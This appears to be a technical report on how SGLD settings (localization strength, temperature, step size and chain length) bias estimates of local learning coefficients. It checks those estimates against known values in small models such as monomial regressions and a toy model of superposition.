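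The Gaussian can exclude neighbours as the ball does if γ grows with N. If γ = c log N for some constant c, the condition becomes cb²/2 > λ₁ − λ₂, which does not depend on N. The estimate then stays at λ₁ when neighbours are farther away than √(2(λ₁ − λ₂)/c), but closer ones still lower it. To exclude neighbours at every fixed distance, γ must grow faster than log N. One choice is γ = (log N)², which grows more slowly than any power of N and so stays below the thresholds Nh and N^(1/k) at which the Gaussian starts to outweigh the loss. To leading order, this schedule should give the true local value at any minimum, however close its neighbours, once N is large enough.

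This argument is heuristic, and there seems to be no published proof or counterexample. The closest results are Larsson's theorem, which keeps the weighting function fixed as N grows, and the two results of Elliott and colleagues from the previous section, which fix either the Gaussian's width or N. None of them covers γ and N growing together, which is the case that matters for the conjecture by Lau and colleagues that the Gaussian-weighted coefficient equals λ(w*) under suitable conditions on γ. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance* states in words that the sampled distribution must stay concentrated in the intended region as the temperature falls. The inequality γb²/2 > (λ₁ − λ₂) log N is a first approximation to when that happens.

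### Why experimenters lower nβ, and what it does

Many experiments use a much smaller nβ than n/log n. The Pythia-6.9B settings mentioned earlier, for example, had nβ = 10. Smaller values are used because the sampler behaves better at such temperatures, as *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* notes. The loss gradient is multiplied by nβ in each step, so a smaller value permits larger steps before the chain becomes unstable.

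Lowering nβ makes leakage somewhat easier to prevent but makes the downward bias much worse. For n = 1,000,000, going from β = 1/log n to nβ = 30 makes the sampled distribution about 2,400 times hotter. The γ required for a gap of 10 is proportional to log(nβ), which falls from 11.2 to 3.4, so the required γ falls from 224/b² to 68/b². At a given γ, however, the curvature below which a direction stops counting rises by the full factor of 2,400. Even if the experimenter reduces γ to 68/b², this threshold is 2.3/b² instead of 0.003/b², more than 700 times higher.

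In the N = 30 columns of the table, no choice of γ lifts the estimate at (0, 1) above about 1/3, and the best value is near γ = 12. With γ = 100 the samples stay well away from the horizontal axis, but the estimate is still only 0.18. The order of the two points is nevertheless correct in every row. At γ = 10 the estimates are 0.33 and 0.13, much farther apart than the 0.25 and 0.24 found at the standard temperature with γ = 1. If the only goal is to rank these two points, the hotter setting is therefore better than the standard temperature with a weak Gaussian. This would not hold for two minima that differ mainly in curvature, where a high threshold can change the order.

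The convergence theorems do not cover a constant nβ. Watanabe's result allows β = β₀/log n for any fixed β₀, and Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, restate it with its error term. Dividing their expansion by log n/β₀ gives a random error in the estimate of about √(λβ₀/(2 log n)) times a noise variable whose size does not depend on n. Noise in the training data therefore affects the estimate less at higher temperatures. Elliott and colleagues prove convergence more generally, whenever β goes to zero and nβ goes to infinity. If nβ stays at 30 as the dataset grows, β goes to zero but nβ does not go to infinity, so neither result applies.

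Temperature affects the estimate even for small models with no localization. Takio and Suzuki estimated the coefficient of a two-component Poisson mixture from 750 data points. The true value is 0.75. They used an older method of Watanabe's that takes the difference between average losses at two temperatures. The mean estimate was 0.777 with β₀ = 1 and 1.5, and 0.808 with β₀ = 1 and 1,000. The wider spread of temperatures increased the bias but reduced the variance from 0.053 to 0.007.

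### Telling leakage from bias

Leakage and an overly strong Gaussian both lower the estimate, but the bias from γ fades as N grows, while leakage gets worse. At (0, 1) with γ = 10, the estimate rises from 0.33 at N = 30 to about 0.45 near N = 10,000. It then falls toward 1/4, reaching 0.44 at N ≈ 72,400 and 0.375 at N ≈ 31 million. With exact samples, an estimate that falls as the temperature is lowered therefore suggests that a more degenerate region has begun to affect it, while a rising estimate suggests that γ is still suppressing some directions.

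The spread of the sampled losses carries further information. In each region taken alone, N K has approximately a gamma distribution, whose mean and variance both equal the local coefficient. This is why N² times the variance of the loss can serve as a second estimator, which Takio and Suzuki attribute to Imai. If the samples divide between two regions, the variance picks up an extra term from the difference between their means:

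N² Var(K) ≈ λ̂ + p(1 − p)(λ₁ − λ₂)².

The extra term is at most 0.016 for a gap of 1/4, which is too small to notice, but it can reach 25 for a gap of 10. An overly strong Gaussian lowers the variance estimate more than the mean estimate, because a quadratic direction that contributes a/2 to the mean, with a below 1, contributes only a²/2 to the variance. A variance estimate well above the mean estimate therefore indicates partial leakage, and one well below it indicates that γ is too large.

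The comparison cannot detect complete leakage, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the two estimators agree again, but on the wrong value. In practice, the variance also contains noise from evaluating the loss on minibatches. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance* estimated that this noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at one checkpoint of a small image classifier, so the comparison is of little use until someone has measured and subtracted the noise.

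## Chain length and step size: how far the sampler travels

The figures in the previous section assume exact draws from the localized posterior. A real chain may stop long before it spreads that widely. The update rule determines how far the noise carries a chain and how many steps the Gaussian pull needs to take effect.

### Movement along a flat direction

Take a direction in which the loss is exactly flat, and let x_t be the displacement from w* after t steps. The loss gradient is zero in this direction, so the update reduces to

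x_{t+1} = (1 − εγ/2) x_t + √ε η_t.

Without the pull (γ = 0), x_T is a sum of T independent normal variables, each with variance ε. Its variance is εT, so the chain typically ends up about √(εT) from where it started.

The pull shrinks the displacement by a fraction εγ/2 at every step. Without further noise, a displacement would fall to 1/e of its size, about 37%, after 2/(εγ) steps. This is the relaxation time. With both effects together, and εγ small,

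Var(x_T) ≈ (1 − exp(−εγT)) / γ.

Along a direction where the loss is flat, the variance of the sampler's position after a very long chain is 1/γ, the variance of the Gaussian prior. If T is much smaller than the relaxation time, the variance is about εT and does not depend on γ.

A short chain therefore keeps its samples near the starting point. Along flat directions, a chain of T steps with step size ε ends with the same spread as an equilibrated chain with localization strength 1/(εT), even if the chosen γ is much smaller.

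The table below applies these formulas to published settings. All rows describe experiments by Lau and colleagues except the one on regression transformers, which Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained to infer a linear rule from examples in the input (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, 2025). The last three columns are calculated from ε, T and γ, which the sources give.

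| Model | ε | T | γ | Distance √(εT) | Prior width 1/√γ | Relaxation time 2/(εγ), in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, about 1,000 parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 1 | 0.07 | 1 | 4 million |
| Deep linear networks, about 100 million parameters | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 100 million |
| ResNet18 image classifier | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 1 | 0.024 | 1 | 10 million |
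| Regression transformers | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 10 | 4 million |
| Digit classifier, 1.9 million parameters | 10⁻⁵ | 400 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Small language model, 3.4 million parameters | 10⁻³ | 200 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 20 |

In the first four rows, the chain runs for at most 0.25% of the relaxation time, so removing the Gaussian would have raised the variance along a flat direction by about 0.25% or less. Chain length limited the movement in these runs, and γ had almost no effect. The digit classifier falls in between, but chain length still matters more than γ there. The Gaussian's pull acts early enough to matter only in the small language model, where it holds each flat coordinate to about 0.1 instead of 0.45.

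In the deep linear network experiments, where N ≈ 72,400, exact sampling with γ = 1 would let a neighbour whose learning coefficient is lower by 10 affect the estimate from as far away as 15. The actual chains moved only 0.07 in each flat coordinate, as if γ had been about 200. A chain with the same γ and ε that ran 100 times longer would move ten times as far, and could give a different estimate at a point with a more degenerate neighbour. For two estimates to be at the same scale, εT must match as well as γ.

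These figures depend on how each source defines the step size. Lau and colleagues and Hitchcock and Hoogland both use the update rule above, which multiplies the gradient by ε/2 and adds noise of variance ε. Carroll and colleagues use the same noise but print γ/2 where the density they say they sample requires γ. Taken literally, their formula doubles the relaxation time to 8 million steps and leaves the distance at 0.45. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024), an earlier account of the deep linear network experiments, omits the factor 1/2 from the localizing term in the density, though its update uses the usual pull. None of these discrepancies changes which factor limited the chain.

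The settings in current software are similar. The documentation of *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026), a Python library for these estimates, includes an example that uses a step size of 0.001, nβ = 30, 200 draws per chain and the default localization strength. If the step size follows the same convention and the chain takes one step per draw, the noise alone would move a flat coordinate by 0.45.

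### What carries a chain farther, and what stops it

The distance √(εT) applies to one coordinate. If k directions are flat, the squared displacements add up and the total distance is about √(kεT). With a million flat directions and the ResNet18 settings, the samples would end about 24 away from w*, although no single coordinate would have moved much more than 0.1. The chain typically moves only 0.024 in any one direction, so it can miss a neighbour much closer than 24 if that neighbour lies in one particular direction. The total distance matters more if the neighbouring region can be reached along many directions at once.

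Minibatches add noise beyond what the sampler injects. If the gradients of individual examples have variance s² in some direction, a minibatch of size m adds about (ε nβ/2)² s²/m to the variance of each step. For the smallest deep linear networks, with n = 100,000 and m = 500, this is about 2% of the injected noise when s = 1, and it exceeds the injected noise when s is above about 7. In an exactly flat direction, minibatch noise is zero at first, because a change that leaves every prediction the same also leaves every example's loss the same. It appears once the chain has moved off the zero set. On a small nonlinear network, Lau and colleagues found that SGLD with batches of 32 gave estimates matching those of a full-gradient sampler for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. But Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*,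 describe sensitivity to batch size and gradient noise as a common weakness of minibatch samplers, and propose a different way of discretizing the motion to reduce it.

The loss itself can also speed up the journey. In the running example, K = w₁² w₂⁴, the chain at (0, b) gets a push toward the more degenerate axis, and the size of this push is easy to work out. (The calculation and the figures that follow from it do not come from a published source.) At a given w₂, the coordinate w₁ quickly settles to a variance of about 1/(2N w₂⁴), where N stands for nβ as before. The gradient of K in the w₂ direction is 4 w₁² w₂³. The average push on w₂ in one step is therefore

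(ε/2) · N · 4 w₂³ · 1/(2N w₂⁴) = ε/w₂,

directed toward zero. N cancels because a colder sampler multiplies the gradient by more but also keeps w₁ closer to zero.

So w₂ follows a random walk with an inward drift that strengthens near the horizontal axis. If we ignore the Gaussian's pull, which is weak over these times at γ = 1, the number of steps to reach the axis is b²/(εX), where X is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. One chain in a hundred reaches the axis by εT ≈ 0.09 b² and half do by εT ≈ 0.42 b², or about 180,000 and 850,000 steps when b = 1 and ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

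A larger gap between the coefficients makes the drift stronger. If w₁² is replaced by the sum of 20 squared coordinates, the coefficient is 10 at the start and 1/4 on the region w₂ = 0. The drift is then 20 times as strong, and X has 41 degrees of freedom. Half the chains have reached the neighbour after roughly 50,000 steps, when √(εT) is about 0.16. The neighbour is six times farther away than noise alone would typically have carried the chain by then. In a network, where gaps may be large, √(εT) can therefore seriously underestimate how far leakage can reach.

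Even so, a short chain leaks less than an equilibrated Gaussian of the same width. With 20 steep coordinates and N ≈ 72,400, the rule from the previous section predicts leakage once γb²/2 falls below about 109. When 1/(εT) replaces γ, half the chains have crossed only once this quantity has fallen to about 20. The advantage in volume takes time to act, so it has less effect on a chain that stops early.

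A barrier of higher loss between two low-loss regions makes it harder for the chain to cross. The running example has no such barrier, because its two axes meet at the origin and the chain can move from one to the other without climbing. Where there is a barrier, the standard theory of noise-driven escape gives a crossing time that grows like exp(NH), where H is the extra loss at the highest point of the easiest route across. With N ≈ 72,400, a barrier of only 0.0002 multiplies the time by about two million. At N = 30 the same barrier makes almost no difference. A low temperature can therefore keep a neighbouring region behind a barrier from affecting an estimate, even if that region would dominate the exact average.

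### When the chain is too short

An experimenter can't avoid leakage simply by taking very few steps. The chain starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, and the average loss has to climb before it reflects the shape of the valley. In a direction with curvature h, where the excess loss is h w²/2, the expected contribution to the estimate after T steps is about

(1/2) · Nh/(Nh + γ) · (1 − exp(−ε(Nh + γ)T)).

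If γ is small, a direction's contribution is close to 1/2 only when its curvature is well above 1/(NεT). This threshold is about 0.02 for the smallest deep linear networks in the table and 0.17 for the regression transformers. For directions with less curvature, the contribution is still rising when the chain ends. Shortening the chain raises the threshold, as increasing γ does, so it involves the same trade-off.

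The experimenter could take larger steps instead, but the steepest direction limits their size. For a quadratic loss, the discrete chain settles at a variance that is too large by a factor of

1 / (1 − ε(Nh + γ)/4).

At ε(Nh + γ) = 0.4 this inflates the contribution by 11%, and at 4 the chain becomes unstable. The largest curvature in the network therefore limits the step size in every direction, including the flat ones. Since this limit is proportional to 1/N, a colder sampler travels less far in a given number of steps. Lowering the temperature can therefore reduce leakage in a short run, although it increases leakage in the exact average. The reverse happened with the regression transformers, for which Carroll and colleagues used nβ = 30 and a step size 100 times the one used for the smallest deep linear networks. Their chains moved six times as far in fewer steps.

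Lau and colleagues regard the step size as the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler may not equilibrate and the estimate comes out too low, while too large a step size makes the estimate too high or causes the run to overflow. They recommend adding steps until the recorded loss stops rising, and they warn that even a slow rise can mean a significant underestimate. They also advise discarding the samples from before the loss levels off (the burn-in period). In their own deep linear network and ResNet18 runs, they discarded the first 90% of each chain.

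Lau and colleagues choose the step size using a check from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which corrects numerical error by accepting or rejecting each proposed step. They compute the acceptance probability without rejecting any steps, and aim for an average of 0.90 to 0.95. They mistakenly advise a larger step when acceptance is too low. Low acceptance indicates numerical error, which a smaller step would reduce. Their acceptance formula also assumes noise of variance 2ε, while the SGLD update adds noise of variance ε, so anyone who uses the formula with SGLD has to insert half the SGLD step size.

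Neither the acceptance rate nor the loss trace detects leakage. Acceptance falls when the gradient changes appreciably within a single step, which happens in steep directions. A step along an exactly flat direction causes almost no error, so a chain can drift far along a valley with an acceptance rate of 0.95. Movement along the zero set doesn't change the loss, so the loss trace can be flat while the samples are still spreading.

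Carroll and colleagues ran eight chains per estimate and discarded the first 2,500 of 4,000 steps. The standard Geweke diagnostic, which compares the average early in the retained samples with the average later on, indicated that most of their chains were far from convergence. They set the diagnostic aside as too sensitive to tiny trends, because the two averages differed by less than 1% at 16 of 25 checkpoints and by less than 2% at 22. They also acknowledged that some chains had not levelled off at the final checkpoints of models trained on few tasks. A drift of 1% is small enough for most comparisons, but the retained 1,500 steps cover less than a two-thousandth of the relaxation time, so comparing averages within them cannot show what the average would become at equilibrium.

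Their way of choosing the step size is more informative about leakage. They varied ε at a fixed number of steps and looked for a range in which the estimate hardly changed. Changing ε also changes √(εT), so a stable range means the estimate does not depend much on how far the chain travels, at least over the distances tested. The final chains ran for 4,000 steps, compared with 1,500 in this sweep, so they went about 1.6 times as far at the same step size.

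### Whether extra steps can do harm

Furman and Lau wrote that too many steps "will never degrade accuracy" and only waste time. In a later paper, Lau and colleagues dropped "never" but kept the claim. If a chain samples correctly from the localized posterior, the claim holds for estimating the exact average over that posterior, since more steps can only bring the chain closer to it. It also holds for estimating the local value if the chain cannot reach a more degenerate point.

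The claim fails for the local value at (0, 1) in the running example. With γ = 1, N ≈ 72,400 and ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷, N times the expected excess loss is about 0.26 after 10 steps and about 0.5 after 50. It then stays near 0.5 for more than 100,000 steps, because w₁ has settled and w₂ has not yet moved far. It falls as more chains reach the horizontal axis, and after several million steps it is near 0.25, the exact average at these settings.

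A researcher who follows the advice on flat traces and stops at, say, 10,000 steps gets the true local coefficient, 1/2, because the chain has not equilibrated. Running the chain to equilibrium gives 1/4. The extra steps make the estimate worse if it should describe the starting point, but correct it if it should describe the neighbourhood.

Burn-in also matters because it discards the samples closest to w*. Along a flat direction, the average squared displacement is εT/2 over a whole short chain but 0.95 εT over its last tenth. Discarding the first 90% of samples nearly doubles the mean squared distance from w* at which the researcher measures the loss. This removes the underestimate caused by the loss still rising early in the chain, but it exposes the estimate somewhat more to neighbouring parameters.

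Excess steps can do harm if the chain wanders to a region with lower loss than w*, because the estimate can then become negative. Lau and colleagues describe this case in the same appendix where they call excess steps harmless, and their suggested remedies include a shorter chain, a smaller step size and a larger γ. Unlike in leakage, the loss itself falls, so this failure is easier to notice. A negative estimate is plainly wrong, whereas leakage can give an estimate of 1/4 in place of 1/2, which looks plausible.

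The running example has a long plateau because the steep coordinate settles within about 50 steps, while reaching the neighbour takes hundreds of thousands. At (0, 0.5) with the same settings, the curvature is 16 times smaller and the distance is half as large. The plateau is therefore shorter: w₁ needs about 800 steps to settle, and half the chains reach the horizontal axis by about 210,000 steps. At (0, b), the settling time grows as 1/b⁴ and the crossing time shrinks as b², so the two become equal somewhere below b = 0.25. No chain length then separates the local value from its neighbour's, just as no γ did for exact samples.

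If an estimate stays level over a wide range of chain lengths, say a factor of 100, the curved directions have probably settled and leakage has probably not begun. If it levels off and then declines, the earlier level is the better candidate for the local value. In a network with curvatures of every size, though, new directions may keep settling during leakage, and the resulting rise and fall in the estimate can cancel, leaving it level by coincidence.

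### No guarantee of equilibrium

So far, this report has assumed that a long enough chain would reach the equilibrium answer. Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that this is not guaranteed for degenerate models. The existing proofs that SGLD and its full-gradient version converge require that the gradient of the log posterior grow no faster than linearly with distance. Some proofs assume this directly, through a global bound on how fast the gradient can change, while others assume there is an auxiliary function that limits the gradient's growth.

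Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks violate these assumptions. The output of a network with M layers is a product of M weight matrices, so the squared error is a polynomial of degree 2M in the weights. They prove that, with probability one, the random training data do not cancel the terms of highest degree. The assumptions can hold with one layer, where the gradient is linear, but they fail with two, where it grows as the cube of the distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland also cite a 2011 theorem by Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden, which shows that the full-gradient version diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly.

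A single coordinate with loss w⁴ shows how this happens. Without noise or pull, one step takes w to w(1 − 2εN w²). If |w| is greater than 1/√(εN), the step overshoots zero and lands farther away than it started. The next gradient is then larger, and the chain diverges. For ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and N ≈ 72,400, this happens beyond |w| ≈ 5.3. The samples normally stay within a few tenths of zero, so no run of realistic length would reach that distance. But Gaussian noise gives every distance some positive probability, so a theorem about all of parameter space has to account for divergence.

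Short chains may therefore still give useful estimates even though the guarantees fail, and Hitchcock and Hoogland report that SGLD recovers much local information in these networks. However, Lau and colleagues lost some deep linear network runs because the chains diverged numerically, and they removed divergent and negative ResNet18 estimates by hand.

Restricting the theory to a bounded region would remove the growth problem, but it wouldn't explain the experiments, whose samplers have no boundary. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore ask what determines a chain's "effective support", the region it explores in practice. The calculations above suggest part of an answer. In steep directions, the loss sets the width of this region. In flat directions, the width is about √(εT) if the chain is short and 1/√γ if it is long. The drift into widening valleys extends the region toward more degenerate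 points, and barriers cut it off. Unlike the round ball in the definition, the region is long and thin, and its shape depends on the loss.

The choice of sampler also changes this shape. One variant that Hitchcock and Hoogland test, SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, gives each weight its own step size by dividing ε by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient, plus a small constant. A weight whose gradients are 100 times smaller than another's can take steps with up to 100 times the variance, so it travels up to ten times as far in the same number of steps. The pull toward w* also takes effect up to 100 times sooner for that weight. This helps shallow directions settle before the chain ends, but it also lets the chain reach more distant neighbours. A chain length that prevents leakage with plain SGLD may therefore not prevent it with preconditioning.

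## Tests on small models with known local values

On small models, an experimenter can compare an estimated local learning coefficient with the value worked out by algebra. Most published tests of this kind start the sampler at the most degenerate point of the zero set. The sampler cannot drift from there to a more degenerate point, so these tests measure the estimator's errors other than leakage.

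### Monomial regressions

In a 2023 paper, Lau and colleagues tested regression models that predict y as x times a monomial in w₁ and w₂, where y is pure Gaussian noise with variance 1/4. Each run used 1,000 data points, full-batch gradients, γ = 1 and T = 10,000. They repeated each run ten times with fresh data. They also sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that explores small models more thoroughly than SGLD.

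| Monomial | True λ | NUTS | SGLD, ε = 0.0001 | SGLD, ε = 0.0005 | Expected from exact samples, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁w₂³ | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| w₁w₂² | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| w₁ | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| w₂ | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| w₁w₂ | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The standard deviations over the ten repeats run from 0.04 to 0.18, so the averages are uncertain by up to about 0.06. SGLD mostly gets the order right, but at the smaller step size it gives 0.10 for both w₁w₂³ and w₁w₂².

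Every estimate is below the true value, although all were taken at the origin, where no nearby point is more degenerate. The last column, which does not come from a published source, shows that two other effects explain most of the shortfall. One is the finite temperature. With nβ ≈ 145 and a Gaussian of width 1, the exact average over the population loss is 0.15 for w₁w₂³, 0.22 for w₁w₂² and 0.37 for w₁w₂. The average for w₁w₂ is especially far below its true value because the origin has multiplicity 2 in that case.

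The other effect is noise in the data. Lau and colleagues used the true parameter as w*, but in a finite dataset some nearby parameter always fits slightly better, so the average excess loss comes out low. For the monomial w₁, the estimate from exact samples is

1/2 − (β/2) χ²,

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. With β = 0.145, this has a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.10, close to what the experiments found. In general the expected shortfall is βν, where ν is the singular fluctuation, a measure of how much the model's predictions vary across the posterior. The last column subtracts this term, using the NUTS estimates of ν.

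In an appendix, Lau and colleagues add priors that vanish at the origin, which raises the true coefficient to as much as 1. In that case, SGLD gave 0.75 at the smaller step size and 0.92 at the larger one, while NUTS gave 0.80.

The model w₁w₂² has the loss of the running example, up to a constant, so we can calculate what a less degenerate starting point would have given. With the same n and γ, the exact averages are 0.23 at (0, 1) and 0.22 at the origin, although the true value at (0, 1) is twice that at the origin. The chains ran for 10,000 steps, which was long enough for this to matter. By the crossing-time formula from the previous section, half of those started at (0, 1) with ε = 0.0005 would reach the horizontal axis within about 850 steps. The settings that roughly ordered the five monomials at the origin would therefore probably have failed to distinguish these two points of a single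 model.

### Larger errors without leakage

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues compared SGLD with exact values on polynomial networks, whose activation function raises its input to a power r. Their networks apply the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in each of L layers, and the matrix depends on only two parameters. At the origin, every exact value they computed fits the formula

λ = 3(r − 1) / (4(r^L − 1)).

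Every test used γ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁵, five chains and 10,000 steps. The estimates were too low in every configuration that gave a number. With r = 2, the error grew from 9.7% for one layer (estimate 0.677, true value 0.75) to 75.2% for five layers (estimate 0.006, true value 0.024). The sampler became numerically unstable for the largest networks.

The loss of these networks is zero only at the origin, so the chains had no other minimum to move to. A more likely cause is that the chains were too short. With r = 2 and five layers, the loss near the origin grows at least as the 62nd power of the distance, so it is almost flat until the chain has moved far. These chains moved only about 0.3 in each coordinate.

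Errors of this kind can also reverse the order of the estimates. For two layers, the true value falls from 0.188 at r = 3 to 0.150 at r = 4, but the estimate rises from 0.081 to 0.093. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that they used a single choice of settings and that the estimator is known to be sensitive to that choice.

Low estimates can appear even in regular models. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to 500 data points. The estimates were below half the degree, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical, so the model stays regular when the inputs are restricted, contrary to Lakkapragada's suggestion that different coefficients then produce the same function.

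Weak curvature is a better explanation. If the inputs are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, the average of x²⁰ is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, so changing the coefficient of x¹⁰ hardly affects the loss. With γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.012 to contribute half its full amount. The sampler therefore misses most of the coefficients, although each adds 1/2 to the true value.

### Two regions of one loss

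The most direct published test uses the loss from the first section with a line of minima and a more degenerate isolated minimum,

K ∝ (w₁ − 1)² (w₁² + w₂²)⁴.

Lau and colleagues estimated the coefficient at the point (1, 0.3) on the line, where the true value is 1/2, and at the origin, where it is 1/4. They used 1,000 data points, γ = 0.2, ε = 10⁻⁴ and 5,000 full-batch steps, and repeated the experiment 500 times. The estimates were lower on average at the origin, and both sets clustered around their true values.

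This shows that SGLD can distinguish two minima of one loss. To find out what kept the two estimates apart, one can put the settings into the formulas from the earlier sections. (Lau and colleagues do not report this calculation.)

The localizing Gaussian had very little effect. Its width is 1/√0.2 ≈ 2.24 per coordinate and the two points are 1.04 apart, so it lowers the weight at the other point by about a tenth. Without its constants, the rule for two regions would require γ above about 2.3 to keep the other region from distorting the estimate at (1, 0.3).

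The test would have failed with exact samples. Numerical integration over the population loss shows that roughly four fifths of the localized posterior lies around the origin, whichever of the two points the Gaussian is centred on. The estimates at the two points are then both about 0.34 and differ by only about 0.01.

The chains did not reach this equilibrium. In 5,000 steps, the noise moves each coordinate by about 0.7, while the Gaussian's pull takes 100,000 steps to have an effect. Any path from the line to the origin must also cross the circle of radius 0.8, where nβK is at least 1.9. This low barrier slows the crossing by a factor of about seven but does not prevent it.

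The standard escape formula is only rough for such a low barrier, but it gives a mean crossing time of about 3,000 steps if w₂ stays near 0 and 10,000 if it stays near 0.3. Some chains that started on the line therefore probably reached the origin before they ended. Most spent enough time near the line to keep the average estimate close to 1/2, but the two averages would have converged if the chains had been much longer.

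The experiment therefore shows that SGLD can separate these regions at this chain length, but not that γ = 0.2 localizes the estimate. If this explanation is right, the estimate at (1, 0.3) should fall towards 0.34 as the chains get longer, which a sweep over T would test.

### Varying γ and the chain length

Lau and colleagues varied γ and T, but not in the two-region test. For the monomial models, they plotted sample paths at γ = 0.0001, 1 and 10,000. At the smallest γ, the chains wandered far from w*, and they warn in the caption that this could cause problems if the chains visit a neighbourhood "with different loss and degeneracy". At the largest γ, the Gaussian dominated the loss. In another set of plots, NUTS covered the posterior better than SGLD, but SGLD still explored the most degenerate direction.

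They also tested their digit classifier with γ = 10, 100 and 1,000 and chains of 100 to 1,000 steps. The estimates rose with chain length and seemed to approach a limit, and 100 steps looked too few. A large γ had a similar effect to a short chain. At most of these settings, estimates were lower for solutions found by entropy-SGD, an optimizer that seeks out wide valleys, than for those found by ordinary SGD.

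The rise with chain length suggests that the chains had not yet equilibrated in the curved directions. They moved at most 0.1 in each flat coordinate, so the sweep provides little evidence about leakage from more distant neighbours. The true coefficients of these solutions are also unknown.

### The toy model of superposition

The toy model of superposition, a small neural network, provides a harder test. It is an autoencoder that compresses several inputs into fewer hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a version with six inputs, two hidden dimensions and 18 parameters. Each input has a two-dimensional weight vector, and at many critical points of the loss these vectors form a regular polygon.

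In a 5-gon, five vectors form a pentagon, the sixth has length zero, and the sixth bias is negative. A 5⁺-gon is the same except that the sixth bias is 1/12. In a 6-gon, all six vectors form a hexagon. Chen and colleagues derived the local learning coefficients of all three algebraically, then estimated them with SGLD, using n = 5,000, γ = 0.1, ε = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps.

| Critical point | Loss | True λ | Estimate (standard deviation) |
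|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.85) |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.27) |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.59) |

The 5-gon correctly receives the lowest estimate. The other two have equal true values, and their estimates differ by less than one standard deviation.

All three estimates are too high, whereas the monomial estimates were too low. The way Chen and colleagues selected chains may have contributed. They ran ten chains from each point and discarded any in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. This rule removes chains that have moved to a better solution, but it also favours chains whose losses happen to be high.

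The published coordinates put the closest 5-gon and 6-gon about 1.5 apart, once their vectors are rotated and relabelled to match as closely as possible. The 5-gon and 5⁺-gon can be much closer. A 5-gon whose sixth bias is just below zero is 1/12, or about 0.08, from the 5⁺-gon, while the noise moves each coordinate about 0.7 over the whole chain.

The two points seem close enough for a leakage test, but their losses differ. The 5-gon is more degenerate, yet its loss is 0.0069 higher, or about 4 when multiplied by nβ ≈ 587. Samples that drift from the 5⁺-gon to the 5-gon region would therefore have an average excess loss of about 4 + 7 = 11 on this scale, compared with 8.5 around the 5⁺-gon. This drift to a more degenerate neighbour would raise the estimate instead of lowering it. That could help explain why the 5⁺-gon has the largest overestimate, although the spread between chains is too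 wide to be sure. The selection rule would not catch such chains, because they move to a higher loss.

Errors were clearer when the sampler moved to a lower loss. Chen and colleagues also estimated the coefficient throughout training runs, using fixed settings (γ = 1, ε = 0.001 and 500 steps). Some highly degenerate 4-gons then received negative estimates because the sampler moved to a better solution, although the order was still correct. For the separate estimates at known critical points, they reduced the step size to as little as 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the most degenerate 4-gons. Many 4-gons cannot serve as an exact check because the loss is not analytic there and approaching from different sides gives different coefficients.

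### Comparisons with more exact samplers

Chen and colleagues also used NUTS to sample the ordinary posterior of the same model, without tying it to one critical point. This tests whether learning coefficients predict how much weight each region receives. The 5-gon and 6-gon should have equal weight when

−0.0206 n + 1.5 log n + 2.75 = 0,

where the three terms come from the differences in loss, learning coefficient and prior density. The solution is n ≈ 601. In the samples, the 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between n = 600 and n = 700.

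This is good evidence for the kind of competition behind the two-region formula, though here the regions also differ in loss. The constants also matter, because dropping the prior term would move the predicted switch to about n = 445. But even NUTS stopped mixing properly at larger n. At n = 4,000, most chains started in the 5⁺-gon region and rarely left it, so the share of samples in each region depended largely on where the chains started.

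Takio and Suzuki obtained accurate estimates with Markov chain Monte Carlo on their Poisson mixture, whose true coefficient is 0.75. Estimates from Imai's variance method averaged 0.754. Takio and Suzuki's method, which replaces the loss at a fixed parameter with the training loss of the posterior-averaged prediction, averaged 0.758 with about a quarter of the variance. Good sampling can therefore avoid errors as large as those of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues. However, the mixture experiment estimates the global coefficient, so it cannot show whether a sampler would recover a higher local value.

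Closed formulas now exist for some nonlinear networks too. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks that square the input to each hidden unit. With d inputs, p outputs and H hidden units, the coefficient at a typical solution is H(d + p − 1)/2, up to a maximum of pd(d + 1)/4. Under further conditions, if a solution uses fewer distinct units, that number replaces H. These formulas could supply known values for a leakage test, but Cullen and colleagues instead test how the estimates change with p and H.

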